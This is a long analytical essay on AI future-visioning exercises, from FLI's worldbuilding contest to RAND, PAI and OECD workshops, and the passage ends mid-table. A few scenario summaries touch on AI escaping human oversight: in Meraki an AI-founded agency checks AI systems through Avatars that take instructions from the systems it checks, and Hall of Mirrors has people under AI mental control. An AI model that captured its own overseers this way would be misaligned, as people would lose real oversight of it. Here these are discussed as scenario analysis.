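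Entrants had to accept several ground rules about the world in 2045. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no large wars or global disasters. Life is generally good, and people have reason to expect it to get better.

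Each entry had four parts. One was a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one figure, such as a change in economic output, for every year. Entrants also wrote two short stories, each about a day in someone's life in 2045, and made a piece of art, music or video. Finally, they answered 14 questions, which the Future of Life Institute listed in its launch announcement. Entrants had to say how AGI had stayed safe, how the world had avoided an AI arms race, and how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% could expect to live. Two of the questions were about which human rights people enjoyed less than in 2022, so entrants could not easily describe a future in which no one was worse off.

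These requirements exposed gaps that a short statement of principles can hide. A team that wrote that countries had "cooperated on AI safety" also had to say what happened in 2029, which new institutions mattered, and how an ordinary person spent the day. FLI wanted large teams that mixed scientists, writers and artists, so it increased the prize with team size, and a team of five would receive double the standard amount.

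### What the rules decided in advance

The contest was meant to help FLI learn what kind of future people want, but every entry had to describe a world with AGI. A team that thought humanity should wait until 2100 to build it had to leave out its main recommendation. FLI had also decided in advance which great powers would survive and that none of them would fight a major war. If most of the entries describe a stable balance between the US, the EU and China, that doesn't show that the entrants expected or wanted one.

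In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Yelizarova says the organisers chose 2045 because it is near enough for most people now alive to imagine living in it. Aguirre says they kept geopolitics fairly similar to the present so that entrants would focus on AI. He acknowledges some tension between a technology that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar. Entrants were supposed to resolve this tension by explaining how people had kept AGI under control.

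The rules therefore asked entrants to explain a happy ending that FLI had already chosen, rather than answer an open question about the future. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas about institutions and policies, which was one of FLI's stated aims, but a much weaker way to learn which ending people prefer.

Several people who commented on the launch announcement thought nobody could satisfy the rules. One expected AI far beyond human ability within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes so rapid that no plausible story could still include the familiar great powers five years later. Another replied that the term "AGI" is loose enough to allow slower development. One person responsible for the rules said FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting, "but not too interesting", and hoped to try more radical assumptions later.

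### Two winning worlds

Mako Yass, a programmer and philosopher in New Zealand, won first prize for his world, To Light. He entered partly because other people had called the task impossible. In *Imagine*, an episode of a Future of Life Institute podcast series about eight of the entries, he describes a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Dove-shaped drones deliver it free. People can also move their minds into a stronger form and live indefinitely, and everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources.

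Yass pays close attention to the dangers that come before this future. In his scenario, researchers develop tests that show what an AI system predicts will happen after its release. When a team reports that a new system predicts human extinction within 50 years, countries are shocked into building safe AGI together. Yass is much less specific about the later changes. He says nobody today could know how people will transfer their minds, and he does not claim to know exactly how the equal shares would work.

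Researchers at two Cambridge centres created Meraki, which shared second prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes Meraki as a world in which a huge computer beneath Antarctica directs a network of regional AI systems called Cores, which help to run society. Most people rarely notice the Cores and deal instead with friendly artificial beings called Avatars, who work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. Many people no longer need to work and spend their time on education or hobbies.

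In To Light, human bodies and minds change the most. Some people refuse the medicine and live in simpler communities, and Yass thinks a good future must leave room for them, although he considers their choice a tragedy. In Meraki, people seem to remain much as they are now, but a system too alien for them to talk to directly has taken over much of the administration. A United Nations agency checks that this system considers the values of different cultures. However, the agency's checks may not be independent, because an AI system founded it and some of its officers are Avatars, who receive instructions from the Cores.

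A person might welcome one of these worlds and dread the other. The judges could reward both because a contest does not have to combine its winners into one programme. For the same reason, the two prizes offer very little guidance on how people should choose between longer lives and better administration, or how much control they should give up for either.

### Appealing but improbable

A detailed future will almost certainly not happen exactly as described. If a timeline contains 46 events, and each has a 95% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all 46 happen is 0.95^46, or about 9%. The same arithmetic applies to detailed disasters. Each added detail makes a future less likely but also makes it feel more real, and readers may mistake that feeling for likelihood.

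The more serious objection is that entrants may reach a good outcome by making convenient assumptions. A commenter on FLI's announcement asked readers to imagine a similar contest about COVID-19 in January 2020. Entrants would probably have assumed that the virus was less infectious and less deadly than it was, and the vaccines more effective, because those assumptions lead to happier stories. A government that based its plans on these stories might then have imposed lockdowns strict enough to harm the economy but too weak to control the virus. With AI, entrants might similarly assume that making it safe is easy, or that it develops slowly enough for governments to keep up.

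The commenter proposed separate standards for facts that people cannot change and actions that they can take. An entry would lose marks for relying on a convenient fact, but not for recommending a very difficult policy, since such a policy can still be worth attempting. One organiser agreed that a future that turns out well because of people's choices is more useful than one that relies on luck, and said FLI would consider changing the rules.

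Jackson Wagner, whose entry reached the final, applied this criticism to himself. He had imagined governments adopting prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and other new ways of making decisions. He admitted in the same discussion that he had made this sound effortless and inevitable when it was unlikely, but he hoped the story would inspire people to work for it. That defence is only partly convincing, because readers need to know that a reform is hard before they can decide how much effort to put into it.

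In Hall of Mirrors, one of the third-place winners, by Michael Vassar and two colleagues, more limited AI transforms society while the only AGI is kept in strict quarantine. Vassar says in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* that his story is "extremely contrived". He thought that if AGI arrived even as fast as it does in the story, people were very unlikely to handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would arrive much later, but the rules did not allow him to write that.

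Hall of Mirrors also stretches the meaning of a desirable future. In its world, medicine is better and energy is almost free, but people live in separate media bubbles and cannot agree on what is real. Vassar estimates that hundreds of millions of them are trapped in pornographic worlds and effectively under the mental control of AI. He still thought it worth showing that someone could make a serious attempt at a realistic and optimistic future. A reader who would hate to live there can learn which freedoms a more acceptable vision must protect.

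### Asking for feasibility as well

The Foresight Institute tried to deal with some of these problems in *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios published in August 2025. They come from its Existential Hope programme, whose earlier competition supplied the scenario for RAND's workshop. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios, interviewing specialists and revising their drafts through several rounds of feedback. *AI Pathways* lists 13 contributors to each scenario, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities. Anthony Aguirre of FLI contributed to one of them.

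The Tool AI scenario describes powerful systems with little ability to act on their own. People use them to speed up science and other work, and obtain many of the benefits that others expect from AGI without building it. Every entrant in FLI's contest, by contrast, had to assume that AGI would be built. In the other scenario, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many separate groups develop technology, with an emphasis on protecting privacy and making society more resilient to shocks.

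According to the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, both scenarios run to 2035 and include the conditions that would make them possible, along with tensions and trade-offs. The d/acc scenario, for example, is hopeful overall, but wealthy communities in it can afford backup power for several days while poorer ones remain vulnerable. The institute calls the scenarios "plausible given specific conditions" and does not predict that either will happen.

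Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about milestones in the two scenarios, which stay open until 2030. The questions can show which milestones forecasters consider unlikely and, later, which ones were missed. It is hard to calculate the probability of a whole scenario from these forecasts because the milestones depend on one another. Foresight also offered $5,000 for the best comments on the questions, which encouraged people to explain their doubts as well as enter a number.

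The detail allowed useful criticism, which a vague promise of "resilient communities" would not have done. A reader of the launch announcement pointed out that batteries are far too expensive for days of storage, that growing food in containers under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than divide their time among several careers. Correcting errors like these would not require abandoning the basic idea.

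The bigger uncertainty is whether the conditions are realistic. Tool AI may be technically feasible but still never come about if companies earn more from systems that act on their own. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents both scenarios as alternatives to a "default race toward AGI", which implies that someone would have to persuade those in the race to stop or change course.

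Nearly all the experts Foresight interviewed preferred the Tool AI future, at least for the near term. But a reader reported that only one of 39 people in his online survey had supported a ban on AI agents. A member of the project team replied that people mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave society free to develop AGI later, and that a permanent restriction might have received a very different response. The apparent support for a vision may therefore depend on how long people expect it to last.

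### Whether a good vision helps people reach it

The organisers of all three projects hope that their visions will influence the present. Russell and Bouée argue that people have to focus on the positive to steer towards it. Aguirre compares society to a person with goals for a career or a family, who may never achieve them but will probably get closer than someone who has none. He adds that parents who thought only about dangers to their children would miss opportunities and weigh risks badly.

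Yelizarova adds that a good future is harder to describe in detail than a bad one because the writers must answer some of the most difficult problems of their time. Even a vision that inspires no one can show where its writers lack answers, for example if they do not know how to prevent an arms race.

In its launch announcement, FLI also argued that vivid pictures of disaster can make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore its probability. FLI hoped to balance such pictures with positive ones. But if vividness has this effect, a moving story about a cure for ageing could also make readers forget how unlikely the cure is.

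Psychologists have tested parts of the organisers' case, though not with these AI visions. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, found that people who had thought about an ideal society had stronger intentions to criticise and change their own. A further study suggested that the effect came from mental contrasting, in which people first imagine the ideal and then compare the present with it. If so, organisers should give participants time to make that comparison after they imagine a desirable future.

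The content of the ideal also matters. The first study in *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, had 124 participants in three groups. One group read about an ecologically friendly city with clean energy and just enough for everyone, another read about a city with immense energy supplies and advanced technology, and the third was a control group. Across the research, the green city tended to increase both motivation and actual behaviour for social change if people liked it. The high-technology city was associated with low motivation even among people who liked it.

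The researchers attribute much of the difference to participative efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can help bring a future about. People tend to expect technology to advance anyway, and most cannot take part in developing it. This is a problem for many visions of AI, which resemble the high-technology city more than the green one. Visions may do better if they give readers something to do. A worker can join a union to pursue Fulfilling jobs, but has no obvious way to help set up a global tax regime.

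Hope also seems to make people more willing to act. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, ran two experiments on climate change with 413 and 440 people. Some chose images of a good future and wrote about it, others did the same for a bad future, and a control group did neither or performed a neutral task. Imagining the good future made people more hopeful, and hope predicted stronger intentions to take collective action. In the second experiment, imagining the bad future had a similar indirect effect through fear. The results support using positive visions, but not abandoning warnings.

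People can also use an ideal future to escape from the present. *What could be?* cites a study in which utopian thinking made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but had no effect on their collective action. Feeling less exhausted might help campaigners keep going for longer, but it is not the result that the organisers of AI exercises promise.

Most of these findings concern what ordinary people intend to do shortly after a brief task, whereas the Forum was also trying to reach ministers and company executives, who already have the power to act and may have reasons not to. A more direct test would give one group of officials a set of policy proposals and another group the same proposals along with the visions behind them. Researchers could then compare which policies each group chose to fund, and check a year later whether the money had been spent.

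## How participants work backward from a future to present action

A detailed, appealing vision can still leave a government unsure what to do first. A minister may like the Forum's "shared economic prosperity" but not know what to put in next year's budget to bring it about. Organisers try to address this by backcasting, which means starting from a described future and working backward to the steps that could lead to it.

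### Starting from the end

Lempert and colleagues used backcasting in RAND's June 2024 workshop and cite Robinson (1988, 2003) as their source for the method. In their version, the organisers present one or more desirable futures, and participants imagine already living in one. The participants then explain how society got there: what people did in the first few years, what happened next, and which surprises helped or hindered them.

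An earlier RAND study, Road to Zero, brought together people who wanted to eliminate traffic deaths in the United States. Suppose such a group sets 2050 as its target. Cars often stay in use for 15 years or more, so manufacturers would have to fit any essential safety equipment to every new car by about 2035. Regulators would have to require it a few years earlier, so working backward from 2050 would give them a deadline in the early 2030s.

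The method also limits how much participants have to consider. If three different things could happen in each five-year period, someone who works forward has to consider 81 possible sequences over 20 years. Participants in a backcast have to consider only those that end in the chosen future. Lempert and colleagues add that people who start from the present tend to stay close to it, and that asking what is most likely to happen can make them passive. In backcasting, participants ask what they would like to happen and how they could bring it about.

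A first step that could plausibly lead to a good future may lead just as plausibly to a bad one. A government that licenses AI developers might keep dangerous systems off the market, or it might protect the largest companies from competition. Someone working backward from a safe and prosperous 2045 will readily think of the first possibility and may overlook the second.

### Scenarios without a preferred ending

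Exploratory scenarios guard against this mistake because they do not have to end well. Planners begin with the forces that could change the future and combine them in different ways. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures produced this way.

The office developed its method with more than 70 experts for an earlier set of scenarios in 2023. They identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate on it. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible or contradictory ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they judged most varied and informative. For the new edition, the office rewrote its account of the evidence and made job losses a sixth factor, separate from how widely people use AI.

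In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Augmented Growth, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but labour markets adapt and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is about as capable but pushes people out of most tasks, and the profits go largely overseas. The other two are Open Frontier, where slower progress still causes considerable disruption, and Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and developers neglect safety as they race.

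A civil servant could use these scenarios to test a British tax on AI companies' profits. The tax might raise plenty of money in Augmented Growth but much less in Transformation Economy, where the government would need the money more.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presents the earlier set, assumes that the British government does nothing new, because policymakers need to test their own ideas against the scenarios. The report acknowledges that this makes all the scenarios challenging, but says that a better future is still plausible. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. Ministers are therefore not supposed to pick a favourite, whereas they might do so with the Forum's six visions.

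The assumption suits some policies better than others. A retraining grant might leave the rest of a scenario unchanged. A successful international agreement on AI would change how far countries cooperate, which is one of the six uncertainties, so the scenario would no longer be a fixed test.

Exploratory scenarios also don't establish what a policy should achieve. A policy might work in all five futures and still do nothing to bring about a sixth that people would prefer. Organisers could combine the two methods by asking participants to identify policies through backcasting and then test them in futures the participants did not choose.

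### A best-selling book in 2045

RAND's participants received two short scenarios and 30 pages of history before they arrived. One scenario, Rising Choir, was adapted from a winning entry in Existential Hope's competition and describes a highly decentralised 2045. The world has two humanoid robots for every person, and they do more than 95% of daily tasks. An AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. collects and combines public opinion so that billions of people can take part in decisions, from local questions to international treaties. AGI does not exist because regulation and technical limits have held it back.

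RAND's staff wrote The Singularis, a scenario about a less decentralised society, to balance a more decentralised one. In this scenario, people augmented by AI live in harmony with people who have refused augmentation or don't have it. Everyone works ten hours a week, and AI systems allocate resources.

The participants split into two groups, one for each scenario. Each group had an hour to imagine that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how AI had helped humanity flourish, contrary to expectations in 2025. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a representative of each group as if the book had just come out. This was clever because an interviewer can ask awkward questions that a group eager to finish its story might avoid.

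The Singularis group found a path in which patients demand AI augmentation for chronic illnesses and disabilities, regulators approve it, and the treatments gradually give people abilities beyond those of any human today. Tracing this path back to the present leads to the question of where treatment ends and enhancement begins, which regulators could start on soon. The participants compared this boundary with the one in sport, where athletes may rigorously control their diets but may not take growth hormone. They also asked who would decide which people could have augmentations, and what to do about any that made people better criminals.

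The Rising Choir group spent much of its hour disputing the scenario. Participants doubted that radical decentralisation would produce a tool like V.O.I.C.E., or that the tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge. They also questioned whether the world economy would grow twentyfold. If that growth began in 2025, it would have to average about 16% a year for 20 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows at 15% a year. The Rising Choir scenario would require slightly faster growth for two decades without AGI.

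The criticism was reasonable, but it left less time for working backward. Road to Zero could start with people who already shared a goal, whereas RAND's participants had not agreed on what a good future with AI would be, or thought much about what it would involve.

### History over lunch

Staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases over lunch. One was about machines that displaced workers during industrialisation. Another showed how technologies such as electricity took time to raise productivity, and how investors' enthusiasm for new technologies led to stock market bubbles. The third was about American monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The groups then met again to revise their paths.

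According to Lempert and colleagues, the Rising Choir group turned in the afternoon from the flaws of V.O.I.C.E. to the 20th-century institutions that new technology might force people to redesign. The group drew on Elinor Ostrom's work on how people manage complex shared tasks without direction from a state. Participants imagined a political or economic shock that would cause a backlash and lead people to use technology for radically decentralised government. They recognised that such a change could turn out badly, though the scenario presented it as a utopia.

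The Singularis group turned to regulation. Participants worried that governments have few sources of up-to-date technical advice apart from employees of large technology companies. They had also seen large companies respond to warnings about AI by proposing licences that could shut out competitors, a risk they identified after hearing about earlier monopolies.

The history lesson may have caused the change, but other explanations are possible. Both groups had already had an hour to criticise their scenarios, and they might have moved on after lunch without the lesson. Lempert and colleagues say only that the historical cases "appeared to play an important role", and acknowledge that they did no formal evaluation. They suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and comparing workshops with and without the cases.

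The cases may also have influenced what the participants discussed. One case was about monopoly, which then became a major theme of the closing discussion. The participants may have recognised a real danger or just talked about what they had recently heard. Organisers could test this by replacing the monopoly case for some groups, perhaps with one about a technology that governments developed themselves.

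The published account may also contain some hindsight. Its report of the afternoon mentions DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less investment than people think. According to the Government Office for Science, the Chinese company released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs in January 2025, seven months after the workshop.

Lempert and colleagues recommend that future participants write their own scenarios, even if this adds a second day, or adapt more detailed drafts based on research. Research by Korinek and colleagues shows the kind of detail such drafts could include. In their extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. In their modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment. A group with figures like these could estimate how many people a retraining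 programme would have to serve and then ask whether colleges could train enough teachers in time.

The policy ideas from RAND's workshop were fairly general. Participants wanted AI governance that would encourage innovation while protecting the public, and they discussed the value of cooperation among many countries. They could have reached both conclusions without imagining 2045. Lempert and colleagues accept that later efforts could produce more definite recommendations, and they propose a series of workshops in which participants suggest policies, researchers investigate them, and the participants meet again to discuss the results.

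### Playing the people who have to agree

Whoever writes an imagined book can have every government sign a treaty, but in a role play, someone plays each government and can refuse to sign.

FLI used role play at a strategy workshop in 2019. Cussins reports in *Strategy Workshop Summary* that players felt they lacked usable tools, even when they held seemingly powerful positions. They also found it hard to act decisively because different sectors, and sometimes members of the same group, did not coordinate. Players gained more control over events when they set up channels for monitoring and communication.

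These results suggest that participants can test a backcast by checking whether the actors named in each step could carry it out. For example, a backcast might begin with "AI companies" delaying a dangerous system. A chief executive may need the support of a board and investors to do this, and may worry that a competitor will release something similar. The backcast therefore needs an earlier step in which the companies find a way to verify one another's promises. FLI's workshop proposed a similar step. Its ten action items included ways for AI organisations to show credibly that others could trust them. Another item was to identify early successes in AI policy that would carry over to more advanced systems.

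Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a role play at a 2026 conference in which participants simulated negotiations on AI between the United States and China. They found that they could not negotiate with the other country until their own side had a unified vision. They also concluded that the best time for talks might be while the United States had a technological advantage, because China would then have the most to gain from them. If they were right, someone working backward from a treaty in 2035 should put domestic agreement well before it, and perhaps schedule the talks for a time when the leading country feels the least need for them.

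Players in a role play may fail to coordinate only because they have just met, have no staff and have little time. Real ministries have procedures for settling disagreements, but also old rivalries that the players lack. Role play is therefore more useful for finding steps missing from a plan than for estimating how likely the plan is to fail.

RAND repeats its exercises to try to rely less on any one group of players. *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 tabletop games from April 2025 to May 2026, in which players discussed how to respond to an imagined crisis caused by AI. Each game lasted two hours and typically had 10 to 16 players from government, business, civil society and research. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers far faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. Because all the games confronted players with disruption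 from AI, this agreement is better evidence about whether existing tools are adequate for such a crisis than about whether the crisis will come.

### Two futures for 2030

At their workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026, PAI and the Windfall Trust also asked participants to work backward, but from two undesirable futures: Slow, in which underemployment spreads, and Fast, in which people lose jobs rapidly. Participants had to identify actions for institutions to start in 2026 that would lead to a better outcome in either case. The exercise therefore combined backcasting with the testing that exploratory scenarios allow.

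The Partnership on AI says both scenarios draw partly on a February 2026 OECD report. This appears to be *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which sets out four scenarios. Two scenarios are easier than four to work through in two days, but they leave out some plausible combinations. For instance, AI might improve very quickly while companies adopt it slowly, and an action that suits both Slow and Fast might not suit that future.

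Participants worked in separate tracks on the United States and on the rest of the world. Small groups took proposals from the starter list, changed them or added others, and voted for the ones they found most promising. The table shows the results reported in the Partnership on AI's summary.

| Track | Proposals that drew more support | Proposal that met resistance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Capital gains and corporate taxes on AI-generated wealth; wider collective bargaining; universal services that do not depend on having a job; broader and more generous unemployment insurance; far more training through community colleges and apprenticeships | Government ownership stakes in leading AI companies |
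| Global | Open-source models trained on local data and in local languages; impact assessments and worker protections in public procurement; a say for workers in how AI is developed and used; global data on how AI affects labour | A pause in the use of AI agents already in operation, to review their effects |

The proposal for universal services shows how a deadline can change a plan. Participants wanted to build on Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, because Fast might not leave enough time to create new programmes. Someone planning for 2045 would have much less reason to start from existing programmes.

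Opponents of the pause argued that it made more sense to deal with risks through design and regulation before companies deployed AI agents than to withdraw the agents afterwards. That is a good reason to act early, but it does not settle what to do about harm that nobody foresees. On financing, participants agreed that society should capture some of the wealth from AI, but they did not agree on how. Those in the global track were especially wary of loans to countries already heavily in debt.

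American participants generally prioritized training in both futures, while participants in the global track more often thought it suited Slow and preferred public investment and social protection in Fast. RAND's players doubted that retraining could keep up. So did participants in an earlier workshop described in the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* (2026), where more than 40 people discussed a 2030 in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%. Policymakers at that workshop predicted that reskilling would not be enough. Given these doubts, the American support for training in Fast needs a better explanation than the vote provides. One possible reason is that training gives people with the power to object little reason to do so, since it does not single out shareholders for a tax or take authority away from managers.

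Many participants felt uneasy that the proposals might be too small for the disruption in Fast. PAI treats this discomfort as a finding in itself. The task may have contributed, because participants were looking for actions that suited both futures, and a programme large enough for Fast could look wasteful in Slow. At Fathom's conference, participants faced only one economic future, in which AI could effectively replace every job by 2030. They arrived thinking about retraining, unemployment insurance and basic income, and left questioning what human participation in the economy was for. Starting from a single extreme future seems to have made this larger question harder to avoid, though it produced less that a legislator could use.

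PAI describes the votes as a snapshot of early support, which further consultations may change. The Windfall Trust was due to publish a fuller report on the scenarios in autumn 2026, and PAI was due to publish its recommendations by the end of the year. Neither appeared in web and news searches on 4 December 2026, although search engines can take months to list a new publication. Another cross-sector group, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, is preparing policy playbooks for "multiple possible AI futures", so legislators may soon be able to compare two sets of proposals.

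### A test for no-regrets actions

PAI asked its participants to help identify no-regrets actions, which are worth taking whichever scenario comes about. This could mean that an action only has to be better than doing nothing in both scenarios, or that it has to be the best choice in both. Voting for the most promising proposals does not test either standard, because a participant may vote for one that would be excellent in Slow and nearly useless in Fast.

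To illustrate the difference, suppose that a government can afford only one of three actions. The table gives invented values for each action compared with doing nothing. Regret is the value of the best action in a given future minus the value of the action the government took.

| Action | Value in Slow | Value in Fast | Regret in Slow | Regret in Fast | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
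| Training | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Universal services | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Collective bargaining | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The low standard does not help the government choose, because all three actions meet it by being better than doing nothing in both futures. None meets the high standard, because training is best in Slow and universal services are best in Fast. A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret should choose universal services, which have a maximum regret of 2.

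A government willing to estimate probabilities may choose differently. If the probability of Slow is p, the expected value of training is 6p + 2(1 − p), and that of universal services is 4p + 7(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 5/7, so training is better only if Slow is more than about 71% likely. Collective bargaining never has the highest expected value, because it beats universal services only when Slow is more than 75% likely, and at those probabilities training is better than both.

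The government might also divide its money. If benefits were proportional to spending, it could spend two-sevenths on training and the rest on universal services, and its maximum regret would fall to about 1.4. Real programmes rarely work this way, since a health insurance scheme needs an office and a computer system before it covers anyone. But participants who vote on separate proposals may miss a combination that is safer than any single proposal.

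A weakness of minimising the maximum regret is that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone adds wage subsidies to the list, worth 9 in Slow and 0 in Fast. The best value in Slow is now 9, so the maximum regret rises to 5 for universal services and 4 for collective bargaining, stays at 5 for training, and is 7 for the subsidies. The government should now choose collective bargaining, although nobody has changed their opinion of bargaining or universal services, and the new option is the worst of the four by this measure. Whoever writes the starter list can therefore affect the result even by adding a proposal that has no chance of winning.

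Participants would also argue about the values, as a union official and an employer would probably rate collective bargaining very differently. Organisers could ask each participant to rate every proposal separately for Slow and for Fast, and to estimate how likely each future is. PAI's participants disagreed about likelihood as well as policy, and separate ratings would show which disagreement mattered more. If two people gave training the same values but expected different futures, better evidence about AI might help them agree. It would help much less if they disagreed about how much power workers should have.

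Vague proposals pass the test too easily. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) recommends seven "no-regret" strategies to help businesses prepare for any of four scenarios. One is to "start small, build fast, scale what works", and another is to strengthen organisational culture and trust in new technology. A manager would be unlikely to regret either, but neither would help her decide whether to spend a million dollars on training or on software.

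Even a specific action that suits every scenario may be undesirable for other reasons or impossible to carry out. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, assess eleven policies for durability across scenarios and also for welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, and feasibility. The additional criteria make it harder to recommend a policy for its durability alone.

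### Waiting for a trigger

A government can sometimes plan a different action for each future instead of choosing one for both. Some groups at PAI's workshop proposed trigger points that would automatically start a response, such as expanding unemployment insurance. RAND similarly recommends emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorise in advance and that take effect when job losses cross a threshold.

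In the invented example, universal services that expand only after a trigger might be worth 5 in Slow, where the government avoids some unnecessary spending, and 6 in Fast, where the help arrives a little late. Compared with the original three options, this one would be best in neither future, but its maximum regret would be only 1.

Other participants objected that governments have created such policies only after a crisis forced them to. This objection is about whether a legislature would pass the law, not whether the law would work. It suggests that supporters should have a complete proposal ready before the next crisis, because legislators may then have only weeks to consider one.

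Whether a trigger activates also depends on what it measures. One based on the headline unemployment rate might never activate in the Slow scenario, because that rate stays low while people lose hours and earnings. In the Windfall Trust's earlier scenario, a trigger set at 11% underemployment would have activated halfway through the rise.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, so legislators would struggle to count only the jobs lost to AI. The Partnership on AI notes that American employers attributed more than 100,000 layoffs to AI in the first half of 2026, and that critics suspect some of them of blaming AI for cuts that corrected earlier over-hiring. A trigger that required proof of the cause could leave people without help while experts argued. A trigger based on underemployment would avoid that dispute, but it needs frequent and reliable statistics. A country that surveys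 its workforce only every few years would first have to improve its data, a proposal that drew support in the global track.

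## How expert panels rank benefits, risks and policies

PAI's participants voted on a short list of proposals over two days. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures started with a much longer list and took more than a year to shorten it. In its first year, the group identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD's November 2024 report presents ten of each. The OECD has published a lot about this process, but least about the step that eliminated most of the items.

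### From 131 items to 30

At the group's first meeting, in July 2023, the OECD set out a plan for it to take stock of possible benefits, risks and policies, choose priorities, develop scenarios, look for gaps in current governance and then make recommendations. Some of the thinking dated from October 2022, when the OECD held a closed workshop on future risks from AI with 11 people from outside the organisation. Seven of them also came to the July meeting, so the group probably began with more ideas about risks than about benefits.

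OECD staff drew up a list from research and earlier events, and members commented on it. The final list had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions". In August 2023 the staff began a survey in which members scored each of the 131 items on two scales from 0 to 10. A complete response contained 262 scores, and some members found the survey too long.

According to the OECD's summary of the September 2023 meeting, members rated importance by answering the question "how important is it that governments focus on this item?" They were told to weigh both the size of the effects and their probability. A score of 8 meant the item was among the most important issues for governments, and 10 meant it was the most important of all. To rate actionability, members assumed the political will existed and judged how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably with the next 10 to 20 years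 in mind. A score of 0 meant governments could do nothing useful, and 10 meant they were nearly certain to succeed almost completely.

The importance question is about where governments should direct their attention, not what future the members want. An expert who expected AI to make everyone richer whatever governments did could reasonably give economic growth a low score. The question also combines the size of an effect with its probability, so two members could both score a risk at 7 when one expected frequent small harms and the other feared an unlikely catastrophe.

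The staff used each item's importance and actionability scores to place it in one of four categories. The name for items that were both important and actionable changed from "low-hanging fruit" to "policy opportunities", and the name for items that were neither changed from "not worth it" to "not high priority". Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult, not that it mattered less.

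The staff then took the most important 20% of items, kept those in the top half of the actionability scale, and used them to describe desirable and undesirable futures. This filter excluded important items that looked hard to act on, which was close to the mistake members had warned about. The desirable futures featured control over high-risk models, good technical safety tools, international cooperation, widely shared benefits, limits on concentrated power, and strong democratic oversight by the public. These are mostly conditions for reaching a good future safely. Unlike To Light and Meraki, which describe daily life, they include little about how people would spend their time.

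In November 2023 the group used scenarios based on these futures to identify policies that would lead towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. Unusually, the OECD published a summary of this meeting that names the speakers. The OECD's *AI Futures* page offers summaries of the first seven meetings except the fourth, which took place at some point before June 2024. By June the list of risks had shrunk from 43 to 38 and the list of solutions from 67 to 66, and the staff had a draft report with a top ten for each list. According to the OECD's summary of the June meeting, members could comment on the draft before the governments' working party reviewed it.

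The published summaries do not include the number of members who answered the survey or the rule for choosing the top ten from each item's two scores. Both could affect the result. For example, a policy that scored 9 for importance and 4 for actionability would rank above one that scored 7 and 8 if only importance counted, but below it if the scores were added, by 13 to 15. The filter that the staff used in September would remove the first policy.

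The number of respondents matters most near the cut-off. With 30 respondents, a tenth-place item averaging 7.2 would have 216 points, and an eleventh-place item averaging 7.1 would have 213. One respondent could reverse their order by lowering the tenth-place item's score from 9 to 5. The OECD cautioned in September that late responses might have moved some items into different categories.

### Ten benefits and ten policies

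The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) is the report that resulted. A blog post, the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, explains all thirty items. The ten benefits are:

- faster scientific breakthroughs
- economic growth and productivity
- less poverty and inequality
- progress on global challenges such as climate change
- better decisions and forecasts
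- better production and distribution of information
- better healthcare and education
- better jobs
- more powerful citizens and civil society
- more transparent and accountable institutions

The table compares the ten policy priorities with these benefits, using the blog post's descriptions. "None" means the policy does not directly pursue any of the benefits.

| Policy priority | Problem it addresses | Stated benefit it serves |
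|---|---|---|
| Clear rules, especially on liability | Uncertainty about who is responsible for harm | None |
| Bans or limits on harmful uses | Abuses of human rights and other misuse | None |
| Disclosure by AI developers | Systems that outsiders cannot examine | None |
| Risk management throughout a system's life | Harm that organisations could have found and prevented | None |
| Cooperation to reduce racing | Companies and countries that put speed before safety | None |
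| Investment in safety research | Misaligned objectives, opacity and dangerous uses | None |
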